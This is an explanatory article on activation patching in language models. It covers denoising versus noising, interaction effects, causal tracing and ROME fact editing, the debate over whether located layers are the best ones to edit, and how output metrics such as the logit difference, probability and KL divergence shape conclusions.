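| | Alice, Mary; John | none | |
| Change all the names so that none repeats | Alice, Bob; Charlie | none | All components relevant to the task |

When the two names change places throughout, the indirect object is still the second name in the sentence. A component that registers only "the answer is the second name" has the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has no effect. (Heimersheim and Nanda describe this change as moving the names without changing who gives and who receives, but their example does change that. Their description fits "Mary and John … John", where the answer is still "Mary" and only its position differs.)

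The choice affects which heads a study finds. Earlier work on GPT-2 small identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Three of them, the duplicate token heads, are active at the second occurrence of a name and attend to the first. Zhang and Nanda changed the giver's name in 500 prompts, denoised one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They looked for two of the three duplicate token heads and detected neither, possibly because their corrupted prompts also contain a repeated name.

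Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar gap with the circuit's four induction heads, which also help detect the repetition. When they ranked all 144 heads by noising, using corrupted prompts with three different names, one induction head came second. With corrupted prompts that only swap the names, all four would fall outside the top 26. The three-name prompts contain no repetition, so the activity of these heads differs between the clean and corrupted runs, and patching can detect the difference.

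So a list of "the heads that matter for this task" is specific to one contrast. Wong and colleagues even write that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task", citing Miller and colleagues, who conclude that what a circuit has to do depends on the ablation used to test it. Each contrast corresponds to a definite question about the model, so the results aren't arbitrary. But two studies that corrupt their prompts differently may disagree about a head without either being wrong.

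Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when exploring, because such changes narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle and noising all the components outside it. If the behaviour persists, the circuit is enough to produce it on those prompts.

### AND gates and OR gates

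Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show how far denoising and noising can diverge. Components A and B feed a third component, C, which determines the output. Let A and B both be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the AND circuit, C is 1 only if both inputs are 1. In the OR circuit, C is 1 if at least one of them is. Patching A gives these results:

| Run | A | B | AND | OR |
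|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

| Effect of A | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising (pure indirect) | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Noising (total indirect) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Interaction | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The results for B are the same, so denoising misses both inputs of the AND gate, and noising misses both inputs of the OR gate. If C were A + B, each direction would give an effect of 1 and the interaction would be zero.

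Denoising tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour in an otherwise corrupted run, and noising tests whether it is necessary in an otherwise clean run. In the AND circuit, each input is necessary but not sufficient, and in the OR circuit, each is sufficient but not necessary. Finding no effect in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

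A component can help determine the output even if denoising and noising it both have zero effect. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three components are 1, and all three go from 0 to 1 between the corrupted and clean prompts. Denoising one component leaves the other two at 0, so the output stays at 0. Noising one leaves the other two at 1, so the output stays at 1. Each component therefore has zero effect in both directions and zero interaction with the rest, although the three together determine the output completely.

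Real components rarely switch cleanly between 0 and 1, but similar structures seem to occur. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the AND gate to a later head that depends on an earlier one, and the OR gate to redundant backup heads. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such gates among the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They searched for the IOI circuit once with noising and once with denoising. They counted connections found only with noising as parts of AND gates, and those found only with denoising as parts of OR gates. Connections found in both searches formed a third group, whose effects should add.

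To check this classification, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component. For the AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. For the OR gates, removing one had little effect. In the third group, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The AND gates typically joined heads with different functions, while the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected if those heads are interchangeable. They note that the method will label some additive connections as AND gates if the noising search returns many more connections than the denoising search, so they kept the two searches at equal numbers of connections.

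### Why a late component can hide earlier ones

Denoising can also miss relevant components, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. No other part of the model matters. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words.

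Noising breaks the behaviour whether it corrupts the vector for "Nobel", the vector for "Peace", the head or the neuron. Denoising restores the behaviour only at the neuron. Denoising the head supplies "Nobel", but the neuron still receives a random word instead of "Peace", and it needs both, as in the earlier AND gate. Denoising the neuron works because its saved activation comes from a run in which both words and the head were clean. The activation already includes their contributions, so those parts can stay corrupted without affecting the answer.

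In a full-sized model, replacing the residual stream at the last position after the last layer also always restores the clean answer, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. If the clean prompt is about the Colosseum, this patch restores "Rome" but doesn't show which layers retrieved it. A large denoising effect in a late layer shows that the information has reached the patched position by that layer.

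More specific corrupted prompts can reveal the earlier parts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing only one of the two words at a time. If the head always copies the previous word, the circuit gives these results:

| Corrupted prompt | Denoising has an effect at | Noising has an effect at |
|---|---|---|
| two random words | neuron | "Nobel", "Peace", head, neuron |
| random word, then "Peace" | "Nobel", head, neuron | "Nobel", head, neuron |
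| "Nobel", then random word | "Peace", neuron | "Peace", neuron |

In the second row, "Peace" is already in place, so restoring the head is enough. In the third row, the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so patching it changes nothing in either direction. Together the rows show that the head passes on "Nobel". To find out whether "Peace" reaches the neuron directly or through some other component, a researcher has to patch single connections.

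## Two studies that located gender bias and stored facts

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used Pearl's definitions to find which parts of GPT-2 are responsible for gender bias. They call the work a first attempt to interpret language models through mediation analysis. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a related procedure to find where GPT models store facts, and then rewrote facts there. Both teams patched components singly and in groups, so their results also provide early evidence on whether patching effects add up.

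### Gender bias in GPT-2

The output measure in the first study is a ratio of two probabilities. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%. The ratio of the word that goes against the stereotype to the word that fits it is 3.1/22.4, or 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio is 13.1. Vig and colleagues define the total effect as the relative change in this ratio:

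total effect = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The direct and indirect effects are also measured relative to the ratio for the nurse sentence. To measure the pure indirect effect, they run the model on "The nurse said that" and give one component the activation it has on "The man said that". For the pure direct effect, they run the model on "The man said that" and give the component its activation from the nurse sentence.

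The experiments on neurons used 2,873 examples, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. Each intervention replaced a stereotypically female profession with "man" or a stereotypically male one with "woman". A "neuron" in this study is one entry of the vector that a layer passes on at the profession's position, rather than an entry inside an MLP. Entries of the word's initial vector also count as neurons. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy of the model with random weights, so the bias came from training.

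The attention-head experiments used Winobias and Winogender, two collections of sentences for testing whether a system relies on stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he". The mediator is a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the other words, so a patch changes how much weight the head gives each word's vector but not the vectors themselves.

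The total effects were much smaller here, at 0.25 for GPT-2 small on Winobias and 1.05 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version. Vig and colleagues calculated these figures after dropping every sentence with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small. On all 160, its total effect was 0.115.

A small fraction of the heads and neurons produced most of the effect. To see how few heads were needed, the researchers built a set one head at a time, always adding the head that raised the indirect effect most. In GPT-2 small, patching ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six heads added were in layers 4 and 5. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word vectors or the first layer.

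Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect when patched. Some of the 134 therefore cancel each other out, which is part of why ten well-chosen heads can match the full set.

The attention patterns of the strongest heads looked plausible for the task. In one example, one head attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words after that candidate, and a third to the other candidate. Two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also had a few heads with large effects. Results for BERT and similar models were mixed. In BERT-large, the effect looked concentrated or spread out depending on how the researchers scored continuations of several words.

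### Whether the effects added up

For the heads, the sum of the separate indirect effects was close to the effect of patching all heads together. Across the GPT-2 models, the two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3% of the joint effect. Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently, each capturing a different aspect of the bias. The neurons gave a very different result:

| GPT-2 version | Sum of separate neuron effects | Joint effect of all neurons |
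|---|---|---|
| distil | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 |

In GPT-2 small the joint effect is 28 times the sum of the separate effects, and in GPT-2 XL it is 78 times. The joint effect must equal the total effect, because the patched neurons include the word's initial vector, and replacing that whole vector is the same as replacing "nurse" with "man". If the output were an affine function of the initial vector, the separate effects of that vector's entries would add up to the total effect without any neurons from later layers. The actual sum includes every layer but reaches only 4.0. Part of the gap comes from the output measure, because effects that add in logits multiply in a ratio of probabilities, but the researchers took the gap as evidence that neurons act in synergy.

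They also checked whether the direct and indirect effects of the same mediator add up to the total effect. For the ten heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small, they approximately did, and so did the effects of patching all heads together. This surprised the researchers because the model is highly nonlinear. They explain in an appendix which condition would produce it. In the notation for the four outcomes, the condition is

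Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The left side is the total indirect effect and the right side is the pure indirect effect, so the condition means that the interaction is zero. The total effect is then the sum of the pure direct and pure indirect effects. The same holds for the relative effects the study reports, which are the differences divided by Y(a′) and averaged over sentences.

Vig and colleagues calculated both sides of the condition for every head and every Winobias sentence and fitted a straight line, which had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The slope means that the two indirect effects were about equal on average. But an R² of 0.78 leaves 22% of the variation unexplained, so the interaction was not zero for every head and sentence. The patches changed the output only a little, which may have helped, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues' condition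 requires the network to be affine only over the range that a patch covers.

For the neurons, the same check would be empty, because patching all of them at the profession's position leaves no direct effect.

### Causal tracing of facts

Meng and colleagues studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", rather than by using a second prompt. The noise came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. The rest of their method, called causal tracing, is ordinary denoising. The researchers restore one activation in the noisy run to its clean value and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" rises. This rise is a pure indirect effect, but its baseline is an input that no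 text could produce.

The researchers ran this procedure on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows, with ten draws of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and they give the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The largest average effects of restoring activations were as follows:

| Restored activations | Token | Layer | Average effect (points) |
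|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream in one layer | last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs in ten layers | last of the subject | around 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs in ten layers | last of the subject | | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs in ten layers | last of the prompt | around 32 | about 8 |

Restoring the residual stream at one layer and position recovers nearly half the total effect, but Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect. They therefore restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together and assigned the result to the middle layer. Others call this sliding-window patching because the window moves through the model one layer at a time.

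The new finding was a strong effect at the last token of the subject, well before the model has to answer. MLPs had four times the effect of attention at that token. The strong effect at the end of the prompt was expected, since the model produces its answer from there.

To see what the early site depends on, the researchers restored the residual stream at one layer but held the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. So the clean vector from a low layer helps only if the MLPs in the middle layers can process it. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values did not produce this pattern.

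From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts. At the last token of the subject, each MLP receives a vector that represents the subject and adds some of the subject's properties to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

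Some prompts differed from the average. In the prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", and in the one about where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame". In others, no part of the subject had a strong effect. The average pattern was similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers had a clearer role in those two models. The pattern also held with other kinds of noise, as long as the noise was strong enough to spoil the answer.

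### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing the model's weights. An MLP's last step multiplies the vector of its neurons' activations by a matrix W. They treat W as a memory that returns the value v = Wk for each key k. The key for the Space Needle is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of its name, averaged over several texts that end with the name. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they search by gradient descent for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), then changes the matrix to

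Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where k* is the key for the Space Needle and C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text.

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small for keys that have little in common with k*. This calculation is exact because multiplication by W is linear. The later layers are nonlinear, so v* has no comparable formula and the researchers have to search for it.

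They tried the method on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one on 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answer should not change, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Competing methods tended either to fail on paraphrases or to change the answers for similar subjects.

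The researchers also repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and those in middle layers carried over best to paraphrases, peaking at layer 18. This was close to the site that causal tracing had found, so the researchers took it as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts.

### Noise or another subject

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment in GPT-2 XL, corrupting each prompt by replacing its subject with another real one instead of adding noise. For this they put together 145 pairs of factual prompts of equal length, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. When they restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a much weaker one with a replaced subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

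They suspect that noise stops the model's normal mechanisms from working, and they found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. A few late heads in the circuit for this task copy the correct name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on that name. When the researchers replaced the repeated name with the other one, the heads showed the same attention pattern with the names' roles swapped. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other.

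Restoring a group of earlier heads that normally direct this attention recovered the whole logit difference after a name replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The effect of restoring one activation after noise can therefore depend both on the information it carries and on whether restoring it is enough to repair a malfunctioning model.

Noise doesn't always produce sharper peaks than replacing tokens. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. For facts, part of the difference may also come from what each method removes. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum keeps whatever the model computes for any landmark, while strong noise may remove that as well. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever possible and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists, though they don't conclude that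 the peak under noise is an illusion.

### One layer at a time or ten together

The finding about MLPs depends on windows, so Zhang and Nanda checked whether restoring several MLPs together has the same effect as restoring each one separately and adding the results. They used the original setup, with Gaussian noise and the probability of the correct answer:

| MLPs in the window | Peak joint effect, relative to the peak sum of separate effects |
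|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

If restoring each of three MLPs alone raised the probability by 1 point, a ratio of 1.40 would mean that restoring all three together raises it by 4.2 points. Across different window sizes, measures and kinds of corruption, the peak from joint restoration was typically at least 20% higher than the peak from adding up the separate effects. The separate effects peaked only weakly, at layer 15, and larger windows made the peak look more pronounced.

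The researchers consider two explanations plausible. One is that when only one MLP is restored, others nearby still add corrupted information, whereas restoring a window blocks all of it. The other is that the MLPs in a window together perform a step that none of them can do alone, such as greatly increasing the correct token's logit. In both cases the effect belongs to the whole window, so it doesn't show that the middle MLP is especially important. Dividing the effect among the layers would require assuming that effects add.

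Windows can also shift where a fact appears to be stored. With a window of ten, the result for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below it, while the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this favours layer 5 over the layers before it. When they made the window smaller, the peaks for individual facts moved towards the first and last layers.

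### Whether the located layer is the best one to edit

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had averaged over many facts. They selected 652 facts that GPT-J outputs correctly and traced each one with windows of five MLPs. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the usual editing range of 4 to 9. They then edited each fact separately at nine different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work better in layers where its tracing effect is large.

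Their main score is the increase in the probability of the new answer as a fraction of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also fitted regressions to find how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, or from both:

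| Edit and measure of success | Layer | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, edited prompt | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| ROME, paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, edited prompt | 75.6% | 6.2% | 75.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds only 0.1 percentage points to the prediction for ROME. This may be because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little to predict. The results for paraphrases are more informative because success varied more within each layer, and tracing still added only 2.4 points.

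Hase and colleagues also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and replacing the answer with the one the model gives under noise. None of these edits made the relationship between tracing results and editing success much stronger. The relationship was strongest for an edit with little practical use, in which they trained the model to give the correct answer even with noise on the subject, as restoration does in causal tracing. With fine-tuning, tracing then added about 3 points. Restricting the analysis to the 74 facts with effects concentrated in a few layers didn't help, and neither did using a second dataset, using GPT-2 XL, or locating facts by setting activations to zero.

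They conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where a representation carries information about the fact during a run, and editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit can succeed in a layer where patching has no effect. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. ROME also searches for whatever vector gives the desired answer, whereas a patch can only insert an activation that the model produced on some input.

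This result fits the conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact. If so, a successful edit in a middle layer can't confirm that the fact was stored there before the edit. Meng and colleagues cite a study of BERT by Zhao and others as showing that changing the order of layers makes little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

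Hase and colleagues don't reject causal tracing as a way to study how models recall facts. Causal tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Their experiments cover short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Later evidence on localisation and editing

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) make a stronger case against using edits as evidence. Earlier work had used probing to link 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model to truthfulness. Adding a "truthful" direction to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

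Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple direction with an edit trained to be as effective as possible at the chosen heads. This worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but the same kind of edit at random heads often worked as well. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five were as effective, and none of those five had a high probing accuracy. The original difference between chosen and random heads apparently came from the weaker editing method. Wang and Veitch located their heads by probing rather than patching, but their argument applies to any claim based on a successful edit.

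The layer that causal tracing identifies can depend on how a fact is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it was layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but they are a problem for methods that edit one layer, because it isn't clear which wording to use when choosing the layer.

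The broader location has held up better. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the last token of the subject, in the MLPs of the early and middle layers. In the diffusion models, edits also worked best at that token. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring how well edits worked. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also measures editing success layer by layer, citing Hase and colleagues' findings.

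Other researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) traces facts in six models and edits the seven neighbouring layers whose indirect effects have the largest sum. That sum equals the layers' joint effect only if their effects add, and Zhang and Nanda found that effects do not add for windows of MLPs in GPT-2 XL. The sum may still identify a good range, since choosing layers only requires ranking the options correctly.

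*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) supports localisation, but selects individual neurons instead of whole layers. On a set of false facts, its method was better than other locate-then-edit methods, including those based on causal tracing, at making edits succeed, extending them to related questions and leaving other facts unchanged. However, the edited models wrote somewhat less fluent text. These results suggest that part of the problem may be that a layer is too coarse a target.

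*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) offers an explanation for why localisation helps in some tasks and not in others. It compares removing biological knowledge, which depends mainly on MLPs, with removing the ability to continue a repeated pattern, which depends mainly on attention. MLP circuits tend to stay in place during training, but attention circuits change drastically, so a location found before training is soon out of date. This is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, because middle MLPs can be a better target than randomly chosen parts of the model even if tracing a particular fact doesn't improve the choice among layers.

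Recent tests beyond factual recall have had mixed results. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections of AI agents to compare editing selected parts of a model with fine-tuning all its layers. In a Qwen model, the selective edit did better in all three training runs, with no loss on a test of general capability. It failed in Gemma, Nemo and OLMo-3 models, and its results in Phi-4 were unstable.

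*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tried four ways of locating what to remove in a model's weights or internal features, and none did better than untargeted edits. One of them, which edits features linked to a concept such as Harry Potter, made the removed knowledge hard to recover. But the same operation on random features sometimes did too, even though it initially removed less of the knowledge. The random edits did not all do the same amount of damage as the targeted ones, so the experiment could not separate the benefit of choosing the right features from the effect of the editing operation.

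## How the output is measured, and on which scale effects add

Vig and colleagues scored their patches by a ratio of two probabilities, and Meng and colleagues by a single probability. Many other studies use the logit difference. The choice affects which components look important and whether their effects add. Effects that add in one measure generally don't add in another.

### What the common measures respond to

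For the prompt about John and Mary, the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total. Zhang and Nanda rescale it for denoising:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A patch that changes nothing then scores 0, and one that restores the clean value scores 1.

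If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, a logit difference of d would give "Mary" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). A patch that raises d by 2 then has these effects on the other measures:

| Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Change in log-probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 to −7 | 0.01% to 0.09% | +2.00 | stays wrong |
| −1 to 1 | 27% to 73% | +1.00 | becomes correct |
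| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | +0.02 | stays correct |

A given change in the logit difference changes probability most when the two answers' logits are close. Log-probability follows the logit difference while the correct answer is unlikely, but saturates once the answer is nearly certain. The rank of the correct answer changes only when it overtakes another token, so if several components contribute, the whole change is attributed to the one that pushes the answer past that token. Heimersheim and Nanda compare probability with the logit difference in GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponds to a jump in probability, which then levels off.

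The measures also differ in which effects they exclude. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally. The head matters for the answer, but the logit difference excludes its effect because it doesn't help choose between Mary and John. The probability, log-probability and logit of "Mary" would all include the effect. The logit also has an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

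The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output distribution with the clean one. It is the sum, over all tokens t, of P(t) · ln(P(t)/Q(t)), where P is the clean distribution and Q is the one under test. It is zero if the two are identical. Zhang and Nanda score a patch by how much it reduces this divergence. The measure is useful for studying the model's full output, but it is also affected by changes unrelated to the task.

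Measuring the output as a probability can miss components that hurt performance. Two heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the negative name movers, lower the score of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the giver's name, the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of 3%, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. A head counted as detected if patching it lowered the probability by about 2.7 points, and one of the two fell short at 2.2. When the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.05%, and neither head was detectable by probability, but both were still detectable by logit difference.

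The measure can even shift where a fact seems to be. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five MLPs in GPT-2 XL and compared the summed effects at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues emphasized the last subject token because of results they got by corrupting the input with noise and measuring the output as a probability. If we keep the noise but measure the logit difference instead, the effects at the middle tokens add up to more than the effect at the last subject token.

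### When damage looks like recovery

The logit difference also has a weakness, which is that it can rise because the wrong answer loses, even if the correct answer doesn't gain. Suppose the corrupted run gives the wrong answer, "John", a probability of 90% and the correct answer, "Mary", 1.6%, a logit difference of about −4, and the clean run has a difference of 4. A patch that makes every token equally likely brings the difference to 0. Its normalised effect is (0 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.5, which looks like half a recovery, even though in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the probability of "Mary" has fallen to 0.002%.

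Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' logits or log-probabilities separately. Probability, log-probability and accuracy do not produce this false positive. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but they recommend computing several, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run.

A KL divergence can mislead in a similar way if it measures only the distance from the corrupted output. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) points out that a change can then score well even if it moves the output away from both the corrupted and clean outputs. The paper, which studies vectors that researchers add to activations to change whether a model refuses requests, instead subtracts the distance to the clean output from the distance to the corrupted one. In its experiments, this directional version gave results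 similar to those from the logit difference.

### Effects that add on one scale only

Suppose two components each add 2 to the logit difference, whatever the rest of the model does. Their effects are exactly additive in logits, but the other measures show an interaction, and its sign depends on the starting point:

| Start | Measure | Neither patched | One patched | Both patched | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
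| −3 | Logit difference | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | Probability | 5% | 27% | 73% | +24 points |
| −3 | Correct answer on top | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| −1 | Logit difference | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | Probability | 27% | 73% | 95% | −24 points |
| −1 | Correct answer on top | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If we score the output by accuracy, the same two components form an AND gate in one case and an OR gate in the other. An interaction can therefore come from the output measure even if neither component affects the other.

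Ratios of probabilities can exaggerate joint effects much more. Suppose ten components each multiply the ratio by 1.6 when patched. Vig and colleagues measured an effect by dividing the new ratio by the original and subtracting 1. On that scale each component has an effect of 0.6, and the separate effects sum to 6. Patching all ten multiplies the ratio by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, so the joint effect is about 109. On a natural logarithmic scale, each component has an effect of 0.47 and the joint effect is 4.7, which equals the sum of the separate effects.

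These invented numbers resemble the neuron result for GPT-2 small, where the separate effects summed to 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3. The scale may therefore account for part of that gap, but nobody has established how much, and the neurons may well interact in logits too. Vig and colleagues repeated some analyses with other measures, including one based on a log ratio, and found broadly similar patterns, but they did not report summed and joint neuron effects on those scales.

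The choice of scale matters much less for the attention heads. A total effect of 0.25 corresponds to a log ratio of ln 1.25 = 0.22, and the two scales nearly agree for changes this small. The finding that the heads' effects roughly add up is therefore better evidence about the network than the finding that the neurons' effects do not.

### The argument for logits

Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit difference splits into one term per component. Let cᵢ be the output of component i at the last position, with the token's initial vector counted as a component, and let u be the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". Then, apart from a constant,

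logit difference = u · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / S = u·c₁/S + u·c₂/S + … + u·cₙ/S

where S is the scale by which the final normalisation divides. The other steps of the normalisation are linear or constant, so they can be absorbed into u and the constant. If S is fixed, the logit difference is a direction in the residual stream, and each component contributes the length of its output along that direction. Computing these terms is called direct logit attribution. It needs only one ordinary run and no patch.

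Heimersheim and Nanda argue from this that logits are the natural unit for a transformer. Their example is a component that subtracts 1 from the logit of any repeated name. On the IOI prompt, it adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary" whatever other components do, while its effect on the probability depends on all the other components. A component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but it cannot easily multiply the difference by 1.5 or raise the probability by 20 percentage points. They conclude that most effects of patching are linear and additive in logit space. They allow for exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the logit difference it receives, but say the assumption seems to work well in practice.

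### How much the final normalisation matters

S changes with the residual stream, so dividing the logits among the heads is only an approximation, as *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) states.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error of direct logit attribution in GPT-2 small. To find a head's exact direct effect, they subtracted its output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. Direct logit attribution keeps the normalisation scale from before the subtraction, and its estimates differed from the exact effect by an average of 49% of the typical effect size. When they fine-tuned the model to work with constants in place of the standard deviations, the error fell to 0%. It was 58% in a control model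 that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept ordinary normalisation.

Errors of that size may not change the conclusions of a particular study. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared neurons' direct contributions with direct effects measured by patching, and the results differed mainly in magnitude. The 49% error is also for single logits. A change in S rescales the difference between two logits, so the error in that difference depends on its size, which may be much smaller than either logit.

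Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for the effect of the scale. If a patch changes only a head's direct contribution, by ΔD, and the scale goes from S to S′, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔD

Suppose the logit is 10, the patch removes a contribution of 0.5, and S/S′, the ratio of the scale before the patch to the scale after it, is 1.02. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, because dividing by a smaller scale increases the size of the remaining contributions. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, Rushing and Nanda replaced one late head's activations with activations from unrelated text. The scale shrank about 91% of the time on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

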